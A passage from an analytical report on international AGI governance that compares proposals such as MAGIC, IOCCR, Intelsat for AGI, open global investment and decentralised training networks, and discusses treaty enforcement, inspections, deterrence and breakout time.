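Another way to deal with the host problem is to choose a host that isn't a superpower. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with the United States and China. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A site in a neutral country would be less exposed to seizure by a superpower, though the host could still give in to pressure from one. A data centre the size of the one in New Carlisle would also need about a gigawatt of electricity, which is a lot for a small island.

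Countries that joined would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above a limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs above a second, lower threshold would need national oversight. Members would check each other's enforcement and stop exporting AI chips to countries that did not comply. Narrow systems, such as those that detect fraud or read medical images, could continue.

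Researchers at MAGIC would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that they could understand and prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would probably be scientific, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Every member could have the discoveries, because copying them costs almost nothing.

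MAGIC's site would be as secret as a nuclear weapons laboratory. Its systems would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate compartments, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues want secrecy particularly because, if MAGIC found a way to give small models the abilities of large ones, anyone who stole the method could use it to make large models far more powerful. They concede that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent ones, and suggest a network of fewer than ten as an alternative. Broad membership is also a security risk, so few people could join the research, although the ban would be open to all countries.

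The proposal has no voting rule, and Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would accept it. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), describes democratic oversight in which development goes ahead once world leaders and AI experts determine that it is safe. But "world leaders" could mean the leaders of 193 countries or only those of the two countries with the most chips. Since nobody else could legally build AGI, whoever decided whether development was safe would have enormous power.

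### Pooled computing and a minority veto

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would start with the large data centres that already exist. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power, for inference as well as training, into a few sites and coordinate the development of safe AGI there. AI research above a computing threshold would be legal only under its supervision, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. Monitors would watch everything that passed between the AI systems and the outside world.

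The IOCCR's structure comes from the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, in which six countries, some of them recent enemies, placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. The Authority could act quickly, but national ministers could constrain it on important decisions and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. The IOCCR would likewise begin with a strong executive. Members would get computing power under quotas based partly on population and need, and would gradually regain control of more of the chips used for inference.

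A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power, with each step needing a larger majority. Around 30% of member states could switch off the computers against the organisation's wishes. In extreme cases a single state could attack a site, so the sites would be in remote areas where few people would be hurt. The notes to *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, do not recommend requiring remote sites, because governments could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to its neighbours.

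The 30% rule would make it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project, but its effect depends on how the treaty allocates votes. With 40 members and one vote each, any 12 could switch off computers that hospitals and banks in the other 28 relied on. If votes were allocated by how much computing power each member hosts, the United States could force a shutdown alone, while all the other members together might have only 25% of the votes, too few to do so. The members would also need a rule for restarting, because otherwise the same 12 could immediately switch the computers off again.

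One argument for the IOCCR is that members would have no rational incentive to defect, since they would share in the benefits and the others would probably catch them. This is plausible for a small member that hosts no chips, but less convincing for one that hosts them and expects the next model to make it too strong to punish.

### Intelsat for AGI

In his plan, Intelsat for AGI, MacAskill puts political feasibility first and therefore gives the United States most of the control. The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). China could join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

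The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise do. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

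The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would sell 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. The remaining 10% would go to states in good standing, meaning those that obey the training limit and do not attack members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these states and half by population, so a country with 3% of the world's people would get about 0.18% of the equity. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, that country's share would be about $1.8 billion a year.

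Only countries that provided more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the equity and would have to buy a seat. New Zealand, though a founder, could also miss out on a seat, because it would have roughly 0.2% if the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies.

Votes are allocated in proportion to equity. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could pass them alone. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need another 14.7 percentage points and the support of five other founders. If all eight supported it, they would together have 67%, just enough to pass any decision without votes from outside the group. If one refused, the United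 States would usually need some outside votes. Nothing could pass without the United States, because everyone else together would have 48%.

These figures assume that all equity carries votes, but companies and individuals would get a share of the profits and no vote. The next table gives the figures without their shares or any that the project has not yet sold.

| Buyers of the 23% | Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | US has two thirds alone? |
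|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100% | 52.0% | No |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5% | 58.8% | No |
| Companies only | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Nobody yet | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |

The United States would thus have two thirds of the votes at the start, and would keep them if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points. The only limit on its power over major decisions would then be the requirement that six founders agree. MacAskill's summary includes that requirement, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out. Any country considering joining should insist on restoring it.

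Major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the values that developers give it, deploying a model and amending the treaty. Pausing a training run is not listed, so the United States might be able to decide alone whether to pause one, within a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes.

### What happened to the original Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States could have built a network alone but shared it with Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries. One American aim was to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

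Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so some European votes were also needed. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

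Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small. The United States had promised to renegotiate the terms, and in a new agreement in 1973 it accepted a 40% cap on its votes. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, gave up that role by 1979. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

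MacAskill's treaty would also be provisional, with final terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But the United States would have much less reason to compromise then than it had over satellites. A satellite network needed ground stations abroad, so other countries had to cooperate, and armed forces had separate systems. AGI could reach foreign customers over the internet, and armed forces could use it too. However, Forethought notes that the United States depends more on its allies to develop AGI than it did to develop satellites. This gives the allies the most leverage before AGI exists, so they should try to settle the final terms at the beginning.

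### A project without the superpowers

Some countries might prefer to build their own frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and infrastructure but could not support a frontier developer alone. It argues that these countries must otherwise choose between relying on American or Chinese systems, which they could lose access to if the owners cut them off, and falling behind without those systems. Downloading open models would help, but they trail the best closed models, and governments may stop companies from openly releasing more dangerous ones.

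The partners would pool computing power, data and researchers. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the available talent because it includes emigrants whom the project would have to persuade to leave American laboratories.

Money is a harder problem. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion, though they warn that the method is unreliable. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including money for five centres with at least 100,000 chips each, due by 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending on computing clusters by the biggest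 American technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026.

Half a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days, so the partners would have enough computing power for the final training run of a strong model. They would have more trouble matching the experiments that come before it, since OpenAI already used around 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and training in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues therefore want the partnership to focus on new methods and on reliability, for which banks and hospitals might pay more.

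Abecassis and colleagues propose a project with a few core sites and leaders who could act quickly under the members' oversight. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff in return for licences, with the exact terms left to the founders. The project would initially depend on American chips, so the United States could still restrict it. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract researchers and push other developers to improve, but those developers might respond to the new competitor by hurrying.

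### Shareholders instead of governments

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model called open global investment. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, investment funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. The companies would also put data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the host government broke that promise. Bostrom argues that property law is more familiar and better tested than any new institution, and that the current system already resembles his model.

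Bostrom compares the fairness of a company open to all investors with that of an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, so ownership of the company would be slightly less unequal. Taxes on its profits would spread the benefits further.

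But ownership does not guarantee influence. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued a billion shares of the weakest class and a million of the strongest, the owners of 0.1% of its shares would have half the votes. The host government could also forbid the company to sell its best systems abroad, leaving foreign investors owning part of an AGI they could not use.

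The model's effect on the race depends on how many companies are competing. If the host helped one company buy its competitors, that company could take more care, but it would have great power. If several companies remained, they would keep racing. Bostrom expects rivals such as China to continue their own projects in either case, perhaps with somewhat less urgency if they owned shares.

### Less racing, more concentrated power

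The main benefit of a monopoly is time, because a developer with no close competitor could pause for months while researchers investigated a worrying result. Suppose that five competing projects each have a 5% chance of losing control of an AGI. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one project does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single unhurried project would be safer overall even if its own risk were 20%. But if a dictator took over one of five projects, the other four might be able to resist, whereas nobody could resist a dictator who took over the only project.

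Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan to slow the AI race without creating a monopoly. The United States and China would set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it gradually, while existing companies kept competing below it. Other countries would have little or no vote, but would receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Companies would have to publish their research so that others could catch up. The plan's designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

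Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but warns that a government might adopt its ban on new open models without its requirement to publish research. A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* extends this objection to every plan for sharing power, arguing that the governments in charge would rationally prefer a nearly identical plan in which they keep the power. One of Plan A's designers replies that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be far less bad than one global dictator. This reply supports spreading control over several countries, but it does not explain how the less powerful ones would enforce their rights.

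A failed agreement could also leave the world worse off. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if a deal collapsed after its members had built up large stocks of chips, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous. This matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to slow AI down, but hardly at all to someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely anyway. The same danger applies to Intelsat for AGI, which would pay for much larger training runs.

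Shared ownership also does not by itself make AGI controllable. Critics of MAGIC's exemption from its own ban argue that if the limit is low enough to be certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if it is too high for anyone to be sure it is safe, MAGIC should not exceed it either. MAGIC's designers would answer that its researchers must prove a system safe before they build a stronger one, but nobody yet knows how to prove this. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing no organisation to build superintelligence. MacAskill expects the joint project to build it eventually, and accepts faster progress in return for more power to stop and start development.

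A shared project would therefore be safer only if someone had the authority to stop it and was willing to do so. The designs give that authority to very different people.

| Design | Who develops AGI | Limits on other developers | Who could stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One consortium | No training above about 10²⁴ FLOP | World leaders and experts, with no voting rule |
| IOCCR | Developers under one organisation's supervision | No large-scale research outside its sites | Around 30% of members |
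| Intelsat for AGI | Companies under contract | Approval needed above 10²⁷ FLOP | The United States by vote, founders by off switch |
| Bridge-power partnership | The partnership | None | Appointed leaders, under members' oversight |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | Set by the host government | The company or its host government |

Under Intelsat for AGI, the country with the most to gain from continuing training would have enough votes to block an ordinary decision to pause it. The other founders would then have to either let the training continue or use the off switch against their most powerful ally.

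## Decentralised development with no owner

Each of the shared projects has an owner, so its members have to worry about who controls that owner. Under another proposal, AGI would emerge from the interacting systems of many developers and belong to no company or government. The Delphi panel ranked this idea third out of five, in a question that gave SingularityNET as an example. SingularityNET is an online marketplace for AI services. Its chief executive is Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also co-wrote the Millennium Project's scenarios.

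### How the marketplace works

A developer with a translation model, for example, runs it on owned or rented computers and lists it in a public registry. The registry is on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers so that none can change it undetected. Customers pay in tokens, a tradable digital currency, which they deposit in an escrow account. A program runs the account and pays the developer for each use. According to NuNet, a spin-off that supplies computing power, anyone can put an AI agent online.

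AI agents can be customers too. An agent reviewing foreign medical studies might hire a second agent to translate them and a third to check the statistics. DIA, which supplies data to blockchain applications, describes how agents negotiate payment, exchange data and build reputations. Supporters hope that as agents combine their skills, the network will become more intelligent than any of its parts.

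Nobody has shown that a market in narrow services can grow into AGI. Goertzel's team is also building Hyperon, an AGI design that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolving programs and could run on many ordinary machines. Hyperon is meant to use a new blockchain, ASI:Chain, which was still in development when SingularityNET and its partners launched it (Mitchell, 2025, *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*).

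### Open weights, shared training and shared control

Decentralised AI can mean three separate things, which people often conflate. A developer can publish a model's weights (its parameters), which lets others download, run and adapt it. Many owners can pool their machines to train a model. Or a community can vote on a project's rules. None of these requires the others. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, but it had trained the model itself and did not let users vote on what to build next. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also distinguishes community training over the internet from training by a single company across several of its own sites, where that company still owns the chips.

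In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and trail the best closed models by some months. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, warns that the United States is falling behind in open-weight models and that AI is moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s were becoming smaller and more widely distributed. Models that many owners have trained together are years behind the frontier.

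### The largest decentralised training runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run that anyone could join. At least 70 participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. In each round, participants trained their own copies for 20 minutes, compressed the proposed changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them. Exchanging and combining the changes took about 70 seconds. A validator tested whether contributions improved the model and chose up to 20 per round. It also penalised participants whose changes helped more on random data than on their assigned data, which suggested they had copied someone else's work.

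Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B's training run used about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The model beat LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, on two of seven tests and trailed it on five. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and even eight of the older H100s would have cost about $250,000 in 2025.

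Cheaper machines can take part if participants split the model between them. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in 40 days. Each machine held only one section, so no participant had all the weights. The run was 63% as efficient as a centralised one on H100s. It used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total.

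Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can gather enough chips to do so this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷, but it would probably have to pay its participants as well as Bitcoin does. Covenant-72B, released three months after this analysis, was no larger than the top of Epoch AI's range for earlier runs.

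Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre (1.5 raised to the power log₈(10,000)).

On the other hand, comparing FLOP may overstate the gap. A run the size of Folding@home's would be at least a fifth as large as the runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The volunteers would also need methods as good as Anthropic's, which it keeps secret.

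Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, because they can attempt tasks separately. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way to train INTELLECT-2. Training started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, so the network still depended on a large company's decision to publish its model.

### Who controls the networks

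SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, whose main authors include members of an elected council, describes a community with some control over grants but much less over strategy. The SingularityNET Foundation still held many of the main powers, and it alone did some of the development. After publicly opposing the Foundation in a major vote, the council wrote that in big strategic decisions "community involvement is not always welcome". It also complained that almost no money went to ethics and safety. The blueprint dates from 2024 or earlier, so the Foundation may have given up more power since.

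Covenant-72B's developers trained it through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own token, TAO. In April 2026, a month after publishing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). According to Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%*, Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling its governing "triumvirate", imposing changes unilaterally and cutting off Covenant AI's income. Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments or that he had forced the company out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Even if Steeves is right, the dispute between the two founders cut the value of every holder's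 tokens by 15% before it partly recovered.

Voting by token can also concentrate power. Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* explains that voting power is usually proportional to the number of tokens held. Suppose five early investors each hold 3% of the tokens and a million other people hold the remaining 85%. If the small holders vote with only a tenth of their tokens, they cast 8.5% of the total, and the five investors can outvote them with 15%. A company or government could also buy tokens to gain control.

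### The case for having no owner

Goertzel has long argued for open development. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that there were alternatives to throttling AGI development or "plunging recklessly into the complete unknown". In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, Goertzel describes SingularityNET as "a network that nobody owns and controls" and compares its struggle with that of Linux, the free operating system, against corporate rivals. SCALE's *The Path to Robust deAGI* (2026), a summary of one of Goertzel's talks, says that such a network can prevent any single corporation or state from capturing AGI.

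Goertzel gives the fullest version of the argument in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He argues that a company puts its shareholders first and a state its own dominance, but a network would blend the aims of its participants. Outsiders could read Hyperon's chains of reasoning but not those of a closed laboratory, which he calls "a fortress with the lights off". Thousands of people could also look for faults and fix them. If AGI can run on ordinary scattered hardware, he argues, governments have no chokepoint to control, so the only real choice is between different decentralised systems.

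That last point depends on Hyperon, or a similar system, matching the models that companies train in large data centres. Goertzel expects this soon, but governments have a chokepoint until it happens. The argument about scrutiny is stronger, and it also applies to inspectors. *Cyber Nano and AGI Risks Decentralized Approaches to Reducing Risks* (2018) argues that an automated system for monitoring weapons would itself need an open, decentralised design to earn public trust.

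Gomes makes a more immediate case for open weights, based on access. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the graphics chips that AI uses. The United States and China have 49 of these regions between them, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without such chips can still download a small model, adapt it to local needs and run it on conventional servers, without sending its data abroad.

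### How far the internet is a model

The Delphi question compared AGI without an owner to the internet. One panellist replied that the internet does have owners, and called such oversimplifications "very dangerous". No one owns the internet as a whole, but companies, governments and universities own the cables, data centres and tens of thousands of networks that make it up. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates domain names and addresses, and the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes voluntary technical standards.

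ICANN has influence because two websites can't share a name, so nearly everyone relies on the same directory. AI agents might need a common directory to find each other, but a developer who wanted to avoid oversight could leave it and keep running their AGI. ICANN and the Task Force also don't decide what people may do online. National laws and the companies that host websites mostly determine that.

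The internet also took a long time to become independent of the US government, which funded its forerunner and kept a supervisory role over names and addresses until 2016, 18 years after ICANN's founding. SingularityNET hopes to finish decentralising before AGI arrives. The internet's open standards also did not stop a few companies from dominating web search and cloud computing.

### Accountability, recall and unequal resources

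"No ownership means no accountability," wrote a panellist surveyed by The Millennium Project. Suppose an agent hires a second agent to design a chemical and a third to order the ingredients, and the product poisons someone. Each developer could truthfully say that their agent had done an ordinary job. The blockchain would show which accounts received payment, but not necessarily who controlled them.

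American courts have already dealt with software that has no owner. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of blockchain programs that hide where money came from. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the sanctions law did not cover the programs that nobody could change, because nobody could own them. In 2025 a jury still convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Governments can therefore pursue the people behind a system, if they can find them, even when they cannot act against the system itself.

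A developer also can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Gomes argues that customers can also remove the safeguards from some closed models, and that restrictions push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. This is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but the owner of a closed model can at least suspend a customer or withdraw the model.

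A model that stayed split among its participants would be easier to stop than one that anyone could download. If nobody had assembled the complete weights, it would stop working as soon as everyone holding a particular section switched off their machines.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a related defence against people who copy part of the network for harmful purposes. It would protect one of Hyperon's most valuable skills, choosing which step of reasoning to take next. The network would divide this skill into secret pieces and use them through secure multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without revealing their pieces to each other. The pieces would never come together in one place, whereas MacAskill's divided keys stop protecting a model when the chips decrypt it. Because the technique is slow, most of the other reasoning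 would run without it.

Goertzel concedes that an attacker could still train an imitation on the network's outputs, or create enough false participants to take control. An authorised group could also misuse the system. The plan also conflicts with the promise of openness, because outsiders could not read the part most worth stealing, although auditors would see records of its use. A much weaker copy might be enough to design a biological weapon, and the larger network's superiority might not help against that.

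Richer developers could still dominate. A Delphi panellist foresaw a "class division among AGIs", in which many free, trustworthy systems would have little power, while others would have immense corporate or government resources. Goertzel argues that a shared network would outpace breakaway copies because it would improve faster as more people joined. That advantage might be enough against a small group, but a large company could take whatever the network published, add its own secret methods and run the result on far more chips.

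### Rules that could still apply

Some panellists who favoured decentralised development wanted governments to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, a law could require a doctor to approve an AGI's prescriptions, no matter who built the AGI. Such rules work well for hospitals and banks, which can lose their licences, but they would not deter a terrorist.

Governments could also act against hosts and companies that deploy models. A hosting site could require safety tests before listing a model and remove dangerous ones. This would slow the spread of dangerous models but not delete existing copies. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for the modified models they deploy. Liability gives businesses a reason to be careful but does little to prevent non-commercial misuse, so Gomes also wants chips that can prove what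 they are running.

Rules based on training compute would cover some decentralised projects. EU guidelines treat the use of more than 10²³ FLOP in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This threshold would cover Covenant-72B but not Pluralis-8B. Both are far below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Although at least 70 participants trained Covenant-72B, regulators could hold Covenant AI responsible because it published the model.

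The chips are harder to regulate. Each Covenant-72B participant used eight B200s, which have about the computing power of 18 H100s, and so would have exceeded the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalent chips. But most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B would have been far too small for inspectors to monitor individually. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training limits which models governments can regulate, at least where enforcement depends on training in large data centres.

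## Enforcement, withdrawal and ending the agreement

A government can prosecute a company that breaks the rules on AI, but no higher authority can prosecute a government. Other states can investigate it, restrict its trade or use force against it, and a treaty has to settle who may decide on each of these steps.

### From a suspicion to a penalty

Suppose an engineer reports that a country has hidden 10,000 H100s in an aluminium smelter, in breach of the MIRI draft agreement. Another member would raise the matter with the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unconvincing, the member could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The United States and China, the Council's initial members, would both have to agree. The accused government would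 then have 24 hours to open the smelter. During that time, officials from another member could watch the site and search anyone who left.

The questions and the notice could take six days. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft's limit. A member could instead request an inspection on the first day, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's answer. A day's warning is not enough time to remove 1,250 servers unseen, but it is enough to erase their records and send a finished model elsewhere over the internet.

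If inspectors found the chips, the Council could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. These decisions also require consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, a finding against itself or a penalty against a friendly country. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Even with that rule, no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

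The proposal by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on American and Chinese intelligence services, with which the technical body would share everything it learned. China would therefore have the evidence even if the United States used its veto, but it would have to act on it without the Council.

### Where the Security Council veto applies

The board of an agency modelled on the IAEA could find a violation by majority vote, but only the Security Council could impose penalties that bind every UN member. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom or France. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member accused of building a forbidden AGI could veto penalties against itself.

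| Stage | Agency modelled on the IAEA | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a suspected site | The agency asks, and a refusal goes to its board | The United States and China must both agree |
| Finding of a violation | Majority of the board | The United States and China must both agree |
| Collective penalty | Security Council, where five countries have a veto | The United States and China must both agree |
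| Action by one state | Its own sanctions, or force in self-defence | Its own sanctions, or cyber and military action as a last resort |

The Security Council veto comes late in the process. It can't stop an inspection, a finding or the sanctions that governments adopt on their own.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the old UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could help restore them but not block their return. The United Kingdom, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could similarly stop chip deliveries after a finding of non-compliance and resume them only if members voted to do so, but it would still depend on the chip-exporting countries to obey.

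### Penalties for members and outsiders

Cutting off computing power is the penalty most directly related to the offence, but how quickly it works depends on where the chips are. If a country uses chips in a supervised centre abroad, the operator can cut it off within minutes. If the chips are on its own territory, an embargo like the one in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement stops only new deliveries, and the existing chips keep working for years. Trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans put pressure on the whole economy, but they also hurt the countries that impose them, especially when the target is as large as the United States or China.

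Article XII of the MIRI draft permits "protective actions", including cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take such action without the Council's prior approval, provided the action was necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member would have to try other measures first. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory or seek to overthrow the government. The Council would review the action afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block any penalty for its own misuse of force.

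Countries outside the agreement would face the same threat of force as members, and more everyday restrictions. MIRI wants members to deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, ban imports of their AI services and forbid anyone to help with their research. Scientists who moved there to continue banned work would risk arrest. But these countries would have no duty to admit inspectors, so the evidence used to justify attacking them might come entirely from spies, satellites and defectors.

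The legal basis for such an attack is weak. Members would promise not to treat protective actions as aggression, but that promise would not bind states outside the agreement. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, allows force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may require action before a superintelligence exists, but many international lawyers reject pre-emptive attacks even against conventional military threats.

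### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how likely detection has to be to deter a government. Let *G* be its gain from cheating undetected, *L* its loss if caught and *p* the chance of detection, and count honest compliance as zero. The expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty is 20, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one third. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is still 20, the chance has to exceed five sixths. Lowering that threshold back to one third would require a penalty of 200. A decisive prize therefore makes any regime harder to enforce, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay on deterrence, points out that governments may see superintelligence as a choice between permanent dominance and subjugation.

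The model assumes that a detected cheat is always stopped and punished. If a veto instead protected the cheat half the time and let it keep its gain, the chance of detection would have to exceed two thirds to deter cheating for a gain of 10, and even certain detection would not deter cheating for a gain of 100.

Suspicion of rivals also raises the threshold. If an honest government expects to lose 5 because its rivals may be cheating, the condition becomes *p* > (*G* + 5) / (*G* + *L*). In the first example, the threshold rises from one third to one half. Good inspections therefore help by catching cheats and reassuring everyone else.

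Real governments don't calculate this precisely, and nobody can quantify the gain from superintelligence. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might be unwilling to risk a huge investment even when cheating would be better on average. Leaders who feared imminent defeat might cheat at much worse odds.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to break the agreement, to build what it forbids. If the penalty arrives later than that, the state keeps its gain, so deterrence requires *p* > *G* / *L*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *G* is the gain and *L* is the penalty. With a penalty of 20 and a gain of 10, the chance of detection must be above one half. If the gain is 100, even certain detection would not deter the state.

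The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to extend the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Other governments would have had most of that year to respond. AI could leave them much less time. A site as large as New Carlisle would need about eight days to repeat Grok 4's training. The 10,000 chips in the smelter would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became six times as efficient over a year, the same chips could then do equivalent training in about 19 days.

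Suppose other countries took 30 days to find a secret site, 10 to agree on a response and 5 to carry it out. Those 45 days would be short enough to stop the run in the smelter today, but not the one at New Carlisle or the one in the smelter a year later.

These training times are for models of a known size, and nobody can calculate the breakout time for a superintelligence. A state would also need time to run experiments and, if a research ban had scattered its experts, to bring them back. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves the chips in existence, but they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to act would be enough.

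### What happened under earlier treaties

North Korea's case shows that a penalty can come long after a clear warning. In 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months' notice ran out. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. North Korea kept its weapons despite the sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

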